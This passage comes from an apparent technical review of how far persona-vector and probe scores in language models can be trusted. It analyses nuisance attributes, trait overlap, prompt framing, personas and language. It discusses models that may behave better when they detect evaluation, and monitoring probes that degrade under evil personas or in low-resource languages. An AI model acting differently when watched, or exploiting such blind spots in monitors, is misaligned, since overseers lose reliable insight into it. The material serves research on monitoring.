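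s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every text with the trait scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when the nuisance N changes and the trait T doesn't. With α = 0.9, changing N moves s₂ 90% as much as changing T does.

When the scores are noisy, the contaminated score s₂ can even look better than the clean score s₁. In this example, both scores have added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is still 0.9. If trait and nuisance go together as above with ρ = 0.9, the AUROC is 0.92 for s₁ and 0.98 for s₂, because the nuisance helps predict the trait. On texts where the two are unrelated, s₁ stays at 0.92 and s₂ drops to 0.85. A researcher who picks the score with the higher AUROC on texts like those in the contrast set would therefore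 choose the contaminated one.

Klein distinguishes convergent from discriminant evidence, a distinction from measurement theory that goes back to the psychologists Campbell and Fiske in 1959. Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same trait, or rises when the trait does. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't depend on a different attribute once the trait is held fixed. Correlations between projections and judge scores are convergent evidence, as is almost all the evidence on persona vectors. A valid score can still correlate with other attributes. If warm replies are more sycophantic on average, a good sycophancy score will correlate with warmth, but it shouldn't differ between a warm and a cool reply that are equally sycophantic.

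### Equally accurate probes with very different sensitivities

Klein tested how much this matters in real activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four main settings that each had a target attribute and a nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was sentiment about the service and the nuisance was sentiment about the food. In biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance was gender. The last two settings used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negations such as "not" and "never" in one, and references to the writer ("I", "my") in the other.

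For each model and setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes, ten at each of seven depths. The ten were one difference of means, five differently configured logistic regressions, and four versions of partial least squares, which extends the difference of means with further directions. Klein resampled the training texts so that ρ was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For the biographies, 0.9 is close to the actual proportions, as 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

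For the restaurant reviews, people wrote the edits that changed only the nuisance. For the other settings, a language model swapped pronouns, names and gendered nouns, or rephrased a few words ("doesn't work" became "fails"). Two judge models then checked whether each edit left the target unchanged. The table gives the average shift in score after such an edit, as a share of the gap between the two target classes, so a value of 1 means the nuisance moves the score as much as the target does. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, with ρ = 0.9.

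| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.97–0.98 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.99 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.99 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In Qwen, changing only the food sentiment moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the distance between bad and good service. When food and service sentiment disagreed, Qwen's most accurate probes did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.69 (0.5 is chance). Klein's placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06, so rewording alone doesn't explain the effect of food sentiment.

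Probes with higher AUROC were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. Among the reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence didn't identify the less sensitive probes either. When the edit changed the service sentiment instead, the score of every probe with nearly the best AUROC shifted by 84 to 119% of the class gap, whether or not the probe was also sensitive to food sentiment.

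In ordinary Amazon reviews, negations are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person references are equally common in both. Yet when Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with sentiment in the training texts, the median shift among competitive probes was larger for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). So a probe can come to depend on an attribute that is unrelated to the target in ordinary text, just because the two were correlated in its training set. A researcher using a persona vector for sycophancy therefore can't rule out a nuisance by arguing that it is irrelevant to sycophancy.

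### What balancing and erasure achieve

Balancing the contrast set can reduce bias in the scores. With ρ = 0.5, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for the best probes in the biographies and both Amazon settings, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen in the restaurant reviews. But an average can be near zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel. For competitive Qwen probes on the restaurant reviews, the median average shift was 0.07, while the median size of the shifts, regardless of sign, was 0.25. Balancing had removed most of the bias across texts, but a typical food edit still moved an individual review's score by a quarter of the class gap.

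Another remedy is to erase the nuisance from the activations before training. Within each target class, Klein computed the average difference between texts with and without the nuisance, removed those directions from all activations, and then trained a logistic probe. At ρ = 0.9 in Qwen, this reduced the shift from 0.83 to 0.34 for food, from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first person. The AUROC fell by less than 0.01 in each case, but much of the sensitivity to food remained.

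A researcher who can only choose among existing probes can reduce the shift by picking the one with the highest AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree. In the restaurant reviews, this lowered Qwen's average shift from 0.69 to 0.54 when the candidates included no erased probes, and to 0.34 when they did.

All these methods need someone to identify the nuisance attribute first, and erasure and selection also need labels for it. This is feasible for length, formality or topic, but much harder for an attribute that nobody has noticed. The contrast sets behind persona vectors may well contain several such attributes.

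### How far to trust the edits

The sizes of these shifts depend on whether the edits left the target unchanged. This is most doubtful for the restaurant reviews, which also showed the largest shifts. The two judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits. Qwen's nearly best probes shifted by 0.46 to 0.89 over the accepted edits and by 0.61 to 1.15 over all 210. The probes ranked in much the same order in both sets, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ is better supported than any single figure. Klein's placebo edits were also smaller than the human rewrites, which makes them a weak control in this setting.

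Removing a "not" to test the effect of negation can also sharpen the opinion. Two other language models checked samples of the accepted edits and flagged 12 to 22% of the negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text. One accepted edit changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary". Part of negation's small effect on the score may therefore be a correct response to a change in what the score is meant to measure.

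Klein also checked the judges by planting known errors in accepted edits. Each judge accepted at most 10% of the edits with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled text. The check had human labels only for the restaurant reviews. The judges also often disagreed with each other, mainly because one was much stricter.

None of the targets is a character trait, and people wrote all the original texts, so we can't apply the numbers to persona vectors. The mechanism probably still applies, since the formula v = u + (2ρ − 1)n doesn't depend on what the trait is. In an additional test in Klein's appendix, the target was toxicity in online comments and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. With ρ = 0.9, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

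### A direction that is mostly topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced topic as a nuisance variable and examined the steering direction itself. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the instructions into five clusters by topic. For each concept, they built a balanced set of texts with the natural mix of topics and a skewed set of the same size, with about 90% of the texts from one cluster.

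Researchers computed a steering direction as the average activation for the concept minus the average over all concepts, which is similar to the usual difference of means. With skewed data, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for 72% of its squared length (0.849² = 0.72). Its steering score on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the known topic direction, the score was 0.583, so topic caused the drop.

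Their own method doesn't need to know the topic. Write S for the scatter of a concept's activations around the common centre, a matrix that records how far they spread in each direction. They compute

A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation that other concepts share. They keep the directions along which A is largest, up to a chosen number, and project the steering direction onto them. Topic varies within the other concepts too, so the projection mostly removes it. With skewed data, the projected direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with topic and a steering score of 0.543, which was 88% of its score with balanced data. In a separate test, five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit. Researchers who already have persona vectors for a dozen traits could try the same thing at little cost.

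This experiment measured steering, and Xenos and colleagues say that using such directions to monitor traits would require a separate evaluation. Still, the cosine implies that moving an activation one unit along the topic direction raises the projection score by 0.849, whether or not the concept changes. How much this distorts a comparison depends on the texts. If someone scores a hundred replies to the same question, topic hardly varies, so it adds about the same amount to every score and doesn't change their order. If they scan a training set that contains recipes, code and love letters, the highest scores may mostly pick out a topic. Choosing similar texts doesn't avoid the problem in steering, because every push along the direction includes the topic.

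### When two traits overlap

Balancing a contrast set doesn't help with overlap, which occurs when u and n themselves point in similar directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the Big Five personality traits from texts labelled high or low in that trait, 5,000 of each. The cosine was 0.682 between the directions for extraversion and openness, and −0.554 between those for agreeableness and neuroticism. Only the directions for extraversion and conscientiousness were close to perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.036.

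Take the unit directions for extraversion and openness, and suppose that a rewrite makes a reply more open to new experiences, moving its activation 5 units along the openness direction. Its extraversion score then rises by

0.682 × 5 = 3.41

although the rewrite may not have made the reply any more sociable. In the same way, a move of 5 units towards neuroticism lowers the agreeableness score by 2.77. Overlap of this kind could also explain why, in the informal test on Qwen2.5-7B, warm replies kept a high sycophancy score after most of the sycophancy had gone.

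Overlap and a skewed contrast set add up. If u and n have length 1 and cosine c, and k stands for 2ρ − 1, then changing the nuisance moves a difference-of-means score by this share of the gap between texts with and without the trait:

(c + k) / (1 + kc)

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| c = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| c = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

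If the directions for two traits have a cosine of 0.7, a score built from a perfectly balanced contrast set still moves 70% as much for the other trait as for its own. Klein found the same pattern in simulated activations, where sensitivity to the other trait grew almost in proportion to the overlap while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. The service and food directions in real restaurant reviews also overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Klein used this geometry to predict how sensitive the difference of means was to food in balanced data, with an average error of 0.11.

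Trained probes can do better here. In balanced data, the nuisance varies among texts that all have the trait, so the Fisher discriminant treats n as a noisy direction and gives it less weight. If n is present in half the texts and the remaining noise has variance σ² in every direction, the share becomes

4σ²c / (4σ² + 1 − c²)

For c = 0.7, this is 0.62 if σ² = 1 but only 0.20 if σ² = 0.05. A trained probe can therefore remove most of the overlap if the activations separate the attributes clearly. This agrees with Klein's results, in which logistic probes picked up the overlap in noisy simulated data but much less of it in the restaurant reviews. A persona vector does not get this correction because it is a difference of means.

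### Do right angles make traits independent?

The simplest correction is to subtract the part the two directions share. Subtracting 0.682 times the openness direction from the extraversion direction leaves a vector of length 0.73 at right angles to openness. If we rescale this vector to length 1 and project onto it, moving an activation along the openness direction no longer changes the score. But moving it 5 units along the original extraversion direction now raises the score by 3.66 instead of 5. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* applies this correction to three components of empathy at once. It regresses each vector on the other two and keeps the remainder, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors.

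When we subtract the part that two directions share, we assume it belongs to the other trait. If the texts labelled high in openness were also unusually sociable, the openness direction contains some extraversion, and subtracting it removes part of what the extraversion score should measure. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues found that forcing all five directions to be at right angles to each other made steering much weaker. They ended up separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

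Scores along two perpendicular directions can still be strongly correlated. If Σ is the covariance of activations over a collection of texts, the covariance of the scores along w₁ and w₂ is w₁ᵀΣw₂. For example, if w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), and the two entries of the activations each have variance 4 and have covariance 3, the directions have a cosine of 0 but the scores correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. Conversely, w₁ and the direction (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but if the covariance of the entries is −3, the scores are uncorrelated because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The cosine measures how much one score changes when the activations are pushed along the other direction. To find out whether two scores rise and fall together in actual texts, one has to compute both on those texts.

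Steering experiments also suggest that making trait directions perpendicular doesn't separate the traits. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models up and down along each Big Five direction, and a judge rated the output from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They then repeated the experiment with directions they had made exactly perpendicular to each other. The table shows averages over the five directions, and the side effect is the change in whichever other trait changed most.

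| Model | Directions | Change in the intended trait | Largest change in another trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Right angles | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B | Right angles | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Steering one trait changed some other trait about as much. Setting the trait directions at right angles to each other hardly reduced this, and it made the text less fluent. The models may really produce these traits together. The judge may also have contributed to the overlap, since traits like these are hard to rate separately. In the rating instructions from the group's earlier paper, "positive affect" counts towards extraversion and "negative affect" towards neuroticism, so one cheerful sentence could change both ratings.

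The side effects aren't always so large. *PERSONA* uses vectors that are roughly but not exactly at right angles. It reports that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect. The smaller side effect may come from the choice of traits, the models or the steering strength.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model acting as an agent. Yap turned the probes into steering vectors and ran the model on 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions. At a fixed strength, all five vectors made the model ask the user for help less often, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that they all mainly move the model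 along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks because Yap measured the traits by counting tool calls. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user and as deferential if it does, so the two measures are exact opposites. A model that calls no tools also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy (1.29 standard deviations), but they mostly stopped the model from asking without making it do much else. The other three vectors give better evidence because they raised the number of tool calls other than questions to the user by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations, including when the vector's intended trait was autonomy or deference.

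The five vectors were nearly at right angles, with no cosine above 0.086. Most come from different layers, and cosines between layers mean little, but the two from the same layer had a cosine of only −0.065. Steering along different directions can therefore produce much the same behaviour. Yap didn't test using such directions to score texts. But if independence, eagerness to use tools and a lack of deference usually appear together in an agent's transcripts, scores for all three will probably rise together, and a high autonomy score could then come from any of them.

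## Does the score keep its meaning when the prompt, persona or language changes?

The score often changes meaning when the prompt, persona or language changes. Even if scores follow the straight line s = a + bt, two texts' scores are comparable only if the intercept a and the slope b are the same for both texts. The persona a model is playing and the language of the conversation can change a and b, and in one experiment b changed sign. The wording of the contrast set also affects what the score means, because it determines which direction the researcher projects onto.

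### One concept, 36 directions

The most thorough test of wording is *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, by Valentin Noël. It studies awareness of being evaluated, which researchers want to read from activations because a model that notices a test might behave better than it would in real use. This awareness isn't a character trait, but its direction is computed like a persona vector, as the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary deployment.

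Many prompts fit that description. Noël wrote six test framings and six deployment framings. The test framings included a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a trial monitored by an oversight team. The deployment framings included a private chat, a production API and an agent partway through a job. Each pairing of a test framing with a deployment framing gave one direction, for a total of 36 per model. The task text was byte-identical throughout, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framings.

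Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. This pattern held across ten models from four families. Reading only the last token gave similar cosines, 0.98 and 0.35, so the pattern wasn't caused by averaging over the words of the framings themselves.

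The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all of them, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. If activations varied equally in all directions, scores from two such directions would correlate at about 0.27 over a collection of texts, and each would account for about 7% of the variance in the other. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual correlation could be higher or lower.

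This looks like an extreme case of the nuisance problem, with ρ = 1. The contrast between a monitored trial and a private chat includes a difference in privacy, and the contrast with an agent's job includes whether a task is underway.

Averaging directions over several framings dilutes such attributes. If any two unit directions have cosine c, the averages of two separate sets of k directions have cosine

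kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.27, this is 0.65 for five pairs of framings and 0.79 for ten. The formula assumes that the pairs share no framings. If the same model writes all the prompts from the same instructions, the pairs may have features in common that are unrelated to the trait and that averaging can't remove.

### The same four models, with opposite trends

Researchers have used these directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. For each model, they score 400 test prompts with the direction, compute the AUROC at every layer, and report the largest distance from 0.5. A direction that ranks the two kinds of prompt in exactly the wrong order therefore counts as much as one that ranks them correctly. The table shows this largest distance for four Qwen2.5 models under three of Noël's pairs, which all use the oversight trial as the test framing.

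| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness of being tested seems to rise with model size, fall, or show no trend, depending on the deployment framing. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

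With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so these trends could look random. Noël checked this by splitting the test prompts into halves and computing the slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full set of prompts. So each framing produces its own stable trend over these four models, which shows that framing matters. The same framing might produce a different trend over four other models.

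### Why more framings help and more test items don't

Noël used generalizability theory to measure how much of the score depended on the model itself. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices the researcher could have made differently, such as which examiner grades an essay. The object of measurement is the thing being compared, here the model. Each kind of choice is a facet, here the framing and the sample of test items.

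The theory splits every reported number into a sum:

score = overall mean + model + framing + items + (model × framing) + (model × items) + rest

The model term is how far a model's average score over all framings and items lies above or below the overall mean. The framing term is how much a framing raises or lowers all models' scores alike. The model × framing interaction is how much a framing's effect on a particular model differs from that shared shift. The variance of each term shows how much it contributes to the differences between reported scores.

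Suppose model A scores 0.20 under one framing and 0.14 under another, while model B scores 0.14 and 0.20. Both models average 0.17, as do both framings, so all the variation comes from the interaction between model and framing. A researcher who uses only the first framing will conclude that A is more aware, and testing more items under that framing will only make the researcher more confident. Adding the second framing would show that the ranking reverses.

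The generalizability coefficient expresses how well a design can rank models. For k framings and n blocks of test items, it is

Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

where V is the variance of a term. A coefficient of 1 means that the design ranks models perfectly, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80. The framing term doesn't appear because a framing that raises every model equally leaves the ranking alone. It does matter to someone who wants to report a model's absolute level, and a second coefficient, which includes such terms, is always at least as low.

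In Noël's main experiment, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. With one framing, as in the published studies, the coefficient was 0.018. We can use the formula to calculate the effect of adding framings or items. If we set the variance of the model term to 1, Noël's figures imply variances of about 46 for the interaction with framing and 3.4 for the interaction with items.

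Unlimited items, one framing: 1/(1 + 46) ≈ 0.02

Unlimited framings, four blocks of items: 1/(1 + 3.4/4) ≈ 0.54

Adding items can't reduce the 46, because every item uses the same framing. Adding framings does reduce it, but even an unlimited number would not reach 0.80 with these items. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. That assumption is generous, because the published scores of the four models span 0.102, while their averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023.

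The low share for the model has two possible causes. The measurement may be poor, or the four models may be about equally aware of being tested, in which case even an excellent measurement couldn't rank them. But the second cause doesn't explain the large interaction. If the models were equally aware and the directions all measured awareness, changing the framing should not reorder the models so much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the 36 rankings of the models was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.74 in simulations where the models really differed.

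### Unstated choices and directions without content

Differences in how the computation was implemented accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than the interaction between model and framing. Noël wrote twelve versions, all consistent with the published description of the method. They differed in which layers counted, whether the average included blank tokens and the token that marks the start of a text, whether long prompts were cut off, and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. At one point in the project, a change in line breaks alone reversed the sign of a main result.

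Persona-vector studies make similar choices when they select layers and average over tokens. Noël's figure doesn't apply directly to them, because taking the best of 24 to 36 layers makes it unusually sensitive to small changes. Even so, two groups that follow the same written description may be computing different scores.

Noël also tested what a direction with no relevant content would score. He used a published study's contrast set, in which 204 questions each appear with two different answer letters. For each question, Noël randomly chose which version counted as the test side, then computed the difference of means. This kept the texts and the method but removed the link with evaluation. On average, these random directions reached 70 to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value was 0.190, while the random directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the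 prompts were formatted.

Such directions do well because the two kinds of test prompt are easy to tell apart. One kind is synthetic multiple-choice questions, the other is real requests from users, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. With Δμ and Σ again standing for the difference of means and the within-class covariance, here of the two kinds of test prompt, the squared gap along a random unit direction in d dimensions is |Δμ|²/d in expectation. The variance is tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the summed variance of all the entries. The number of dimensions cancels:

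expected (d′)² ≈ |Δμ|² / tr(Σ)

A random direction therefore separates two groups of texts whenever they differ enough overall, even if activations have thousands of entries. The AUROC predicted from Noël's data is 0.57 at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.60. Choosing the best of many layers raises the AUROC further. An AUROC of 0.7 for a trait score is therefore weak evidence if the texts with the trait also differ from the others in format or source.

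### How far the result reaches

Noël chose the framings, and a more uniform set would have produced less disagreement. Noël replies that the correlations from two published studies both fall inside the range of the 36 pairs, although each study used one framing chosen in good faith. This is weak support, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any correlation. Noël also concedes that the size of the framing effect is specific to this design. A better reply is in the appendix, which prints several of the framings in full. They read like prompts a researcher could easily have written, and the usual method would not rule them out.

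One of the two published results also held after the correction Noël could apply. Chaudhary and colleagues had found that the score rises with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.60. When Noël subtracted what choosing the best layer contributes by chance, the correlation fell only to 0.56. Testing whether the result depends on framing would require new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

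The main experiment used small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël later repeated it on two more series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the latter with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Both positive and negative correlations appeared again, and the interaction with framing always had a larger share than the model itself. The model's share was 2 to 3% in Qwen3 and 13% in OLMo-2, where 83% of the framing pairs agreed on a positive trend. The dependence on framing therefore holds in all three series, but the model's 0.8% share in the main experiment is the most extreme value.

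Persona vectors might depend less on framing, because researchers usually compute them from the model's replies to many questions instead of from the prompts. *PERSONA* provides a little evidence for this. Its vectors steered Llama 3 8B well no matter which language model wrote the contrasting prompts, even if it was a small open one. But vectors that all steer well can still give scores that agree poorly, because even nearly perpendicular directions can steer a model in much the same way.

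### When the model plays someone else

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) recomputed trait vectors under different persona prompts. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the persona, and differences between vectors correlated with differences in how well they worked as probes. The paper concludes that probes may get worse as a model moves away from its usual assistant persona, which is when someone monitoring it most needs them.

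Some of this dependence may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the persona. Noël's directions turned by 68 degrees on average even though no prompt asked the model to play a character. A fair comparison would therefore compute vectors under several differently worded prompts for each persona. Only a difference between personas larger than the difference between wordings would show that the model represents the trait differently when it plays someone else.

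A persona can also change what a fixed direction measures. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied preferences instead of a trait. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, used the choices to give each task a value, and trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activation at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87.

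They then took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and scored a reply that carried out each task. For the ordinary assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. With a probe based on a separate text-embedding model, applied to the same conversations, harmful tasks scored lower in both cases (−3.23 and −1.01). The reversal is therefore less likely to have come only from the words of the persona prompt.

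Whether the probe kept its meaning depends on what its users thought it measured. It still gave higher scores to tasks the current character preferred. In tests on the ordinary assistant, it would also have looked much like a measure of how harmless a task is, but that relationship reversed when the character changed. A sycophancy score could be ambiguous in the same way. It might track agreement with the user, or something that accompanies agreement only while the model is acting as a helpful assistant.

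Even as a measure of preferences, the probe was much less accurate for the evil character. Its predictions correlated with that character's choices at 0.24, accounting for 6% of the variance, compared with 75% for the assistant. Gilg and colleagues rightly compare the 0.24 with −0.15, the correlation between the assistant's preferences and the evil character's, so the probe was measuring more than the assistant's preferences. They tested all pairs among seven personas and found some transfer in every case, along with a measurable bias towards the persona used to train the probe.

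Probes transferred less reliably when the persona came from fine-tuning. Transfer was essentially zero in both directions between the default assistant and a version of Qwen 3.5 122B fine-tuned to be a sadist. But probes did transfer between fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B. The two tests differ in model, size and type of character, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

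Fine-tuning can also change scores without changing the direction. If it shifts every activation by the same vector, the difference of means stays the same, but a changes and every score changes with it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures and trained truth probes on both the neutral model and each fine-tuned one. If the two probes point in the same direction, the representation of truth has probably not changed direction, but the average scores still need a separate check.

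One possible remedy is to restrict a probe to the main axes along which personas differ. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* reports that probes trained on projections onto these axes generalized to new datasets better than probes trained on full activations. However, these probes detect harmful behaviours, and generalizing to a new dataset does not show that a probe would generalize to a new persona.

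### An English axis in 31 languages

Researchers almost always compute trait directions from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris studied the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-playing towards the default assistant, in other languages. They translated 30 role prompts and 50 questions into 30 languages and computed a separate axis for each language in Qwen3 32B.

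| | Cosine with the English axis |
| --- | --- |
| English, second run | 0.969 |
| Spanish (highest) | 0.911 |
| High-resource languages, average | 0.846 |
| Medium-resource languages, average | 0.777 |
| Low-resource languages, average | 0.577 |
| Swahili (lowest) | 0.378 |

"Resource" means a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Random variation explains little of the gap. Two runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, and correcting for the noise in both languages raises the cosine with English only from 0.378 to about 0.41. The trend also remained when the researchers controlled for vocabulary similarity to English. Chinese was the main exception, with a cosine of 0.62 despite being a high-resource language.

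Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the persona-vector method, contrasting the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. These vectors matched their English versions somewhat better, at 0.918 for high-resource languages and 0.713 for low-resource ones. Other directions may depend less on language. The researchers cite earlier work in which refusal directions were nearly parallel across 14 languages.

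A lower cosine makes the English axis less sensitive. Suppose that two conversations, one in Spanish and one in Swahili, each move the model 10 units along the axis of their own language. On the English axis, the moves register as

Spanish: 10 × 0.911 = 9.1

Swahili: 10 × 0.378 = 3.8

Because b changed, someone who watched only the English scores would think the Spanish conversation had drifted more than twice as far.

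The default assistant's score also changes with language. For each language, the researchers took the assistant's average activation with no role prompt and projected it onto the English axis. They then subtracted the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for activation capping and averaged the result over layers 46 to 53. The result was above zero only in English. In the other 30 languages, the default assistant was already below the floor, so capping with the English setting would alter the model's activations even when nothing had gone wrong. The projection tended to be lower for languages with fewer resources, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between projection and resource level. Cutting all replies to their first 96 tokens hardly changed this.

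Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is closer to role-playing in low-resource languages, which would fit the higher success of jailbreaks in those languages. But the projection also depends on the length of the activations. At layer 32, their average length ranged from 123 for Greek to 184 for Chinese and tended to be larger for high-resource languages. If an activation keeps its angle to the axis but shrinks from 184 to 123, its projection falls by a third. The researchers corrected for this in the length of each language's axis but not in the projection of the default state. Chinese has the largest activations, and its default state is closer to the English assistant than that of any other non-English language, as we would expect if activation length affected the results.

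They tested their suggestion by measuring how far the harmful replies to a role-playing jailbreak lay from each language's default state on the English axis. This time they corrected for activation size, and the distance averaged 8.0% of the typical activation length in high-resource languages and 5.7% in low-resource ones. These averages cover only two and three languages respectively, and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap could also arise because the English axis is less sensitive in low-resource languages, which makes every movement in them look smaller.

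The difference in geometry had a modest effect on behaviour. In nine languages, the researchers used the same jailbreak and steered the model away from the assistant. The model gave clearly harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often when steered along a language's own axis than along the English axis. So the English axis still produces much of the steering effect. All of these results rest on machine translations that no native speaker checked and on a judge model that may be less accurate in some languages. The trends in alignment and default position reappeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

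### Which scores can be compared?

The safest comparison is between texts that one model processed under the same prompt, in the same language and with the same direction, because a and b are then roughly the same for all the texts. The wording of the contrast set still determines which trait the scores rank. Two researchers who score the same hundred replies for sycophancy, each with their own contrast set, could rank them differently without either making a mistake.

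Conversations usually differ in language, persona or both. If c stands for these conditions, the difference between two scores is

s₂ − s₁ = (a_c₂ − a_c₁) + b_c₂t₂ − b_c₁t₁

A researcher can remove the first bracket by subtracting the score of a neutral reply given under the same conditions. The default assistant's score in Swahili then becomes the zero point for Swahili conversations, so a low starting score isn't mistaken for drift. To correct b, the researcher also needs texts with a known strength of the trait in each language, or under each persona, to measure how much the score rises as the trait gets stronger.

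A score's meaning may change even within one conversation. Gilg and colleagues report that Lampinen and colleagues (2026) showed that apparently meaningful directions, such as one for factuality, can reorganise over a conversation to fit the role the model is playing. A score that falls from turn 1 to turn 15 may therefore reflect a weaker trait, a new zero point or a direction that no longer measures the same thing. Scoring a few fixed test sentences at both points would help tell these apart, since the trait in those sentences doesn't change.

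Comparisons between models are the hardest to justify. Raw scores have different units in each model, and transferring a probe through a linear map gives both models the same contrast set but doesn't put their scores on the same scale. AUROC has no units, but a number based on it still rose with model size under some of Noël's framings and fell under others. A researcher who wants to rank models should compute the score under many framings, varying both sides of the contrast, and report every result. If the models' order changes between framings, their average order isn't very informative.

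## Does successful steering show that the score measures the trait?

Successful steering is only weak evidence that a projection score measures the trait. If adding a direction makes a model sycophantic, it doesn't follow that the model represents sycophancy with that direction, or that a text's projection onto it shows how sycophantic the text is. A direction can steer well even if its projection scores measure the trait poorly, and one with accurate scores can have no effect when researchers add it.

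### A score that rises automatically

Adding αv̂ to the activations at a layer raises the projection onto v̂ at that layer by exactly α, even if the addition doesn't affect what the later layers compute and the output text stays the same. A rise in the score during steering therefore doesn't support the claim that the score measures the trait.

Reading the score at the next layer only partly solves the problem. Each layer adds an update f(h) to its input, so the push itself passes through unchanged. If v̂′ is the unit direction for the trait at the next layer, steering changes the score there by

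α(v̂′·v̂) + v̂′·[f(h + αv̂) − f(h)]

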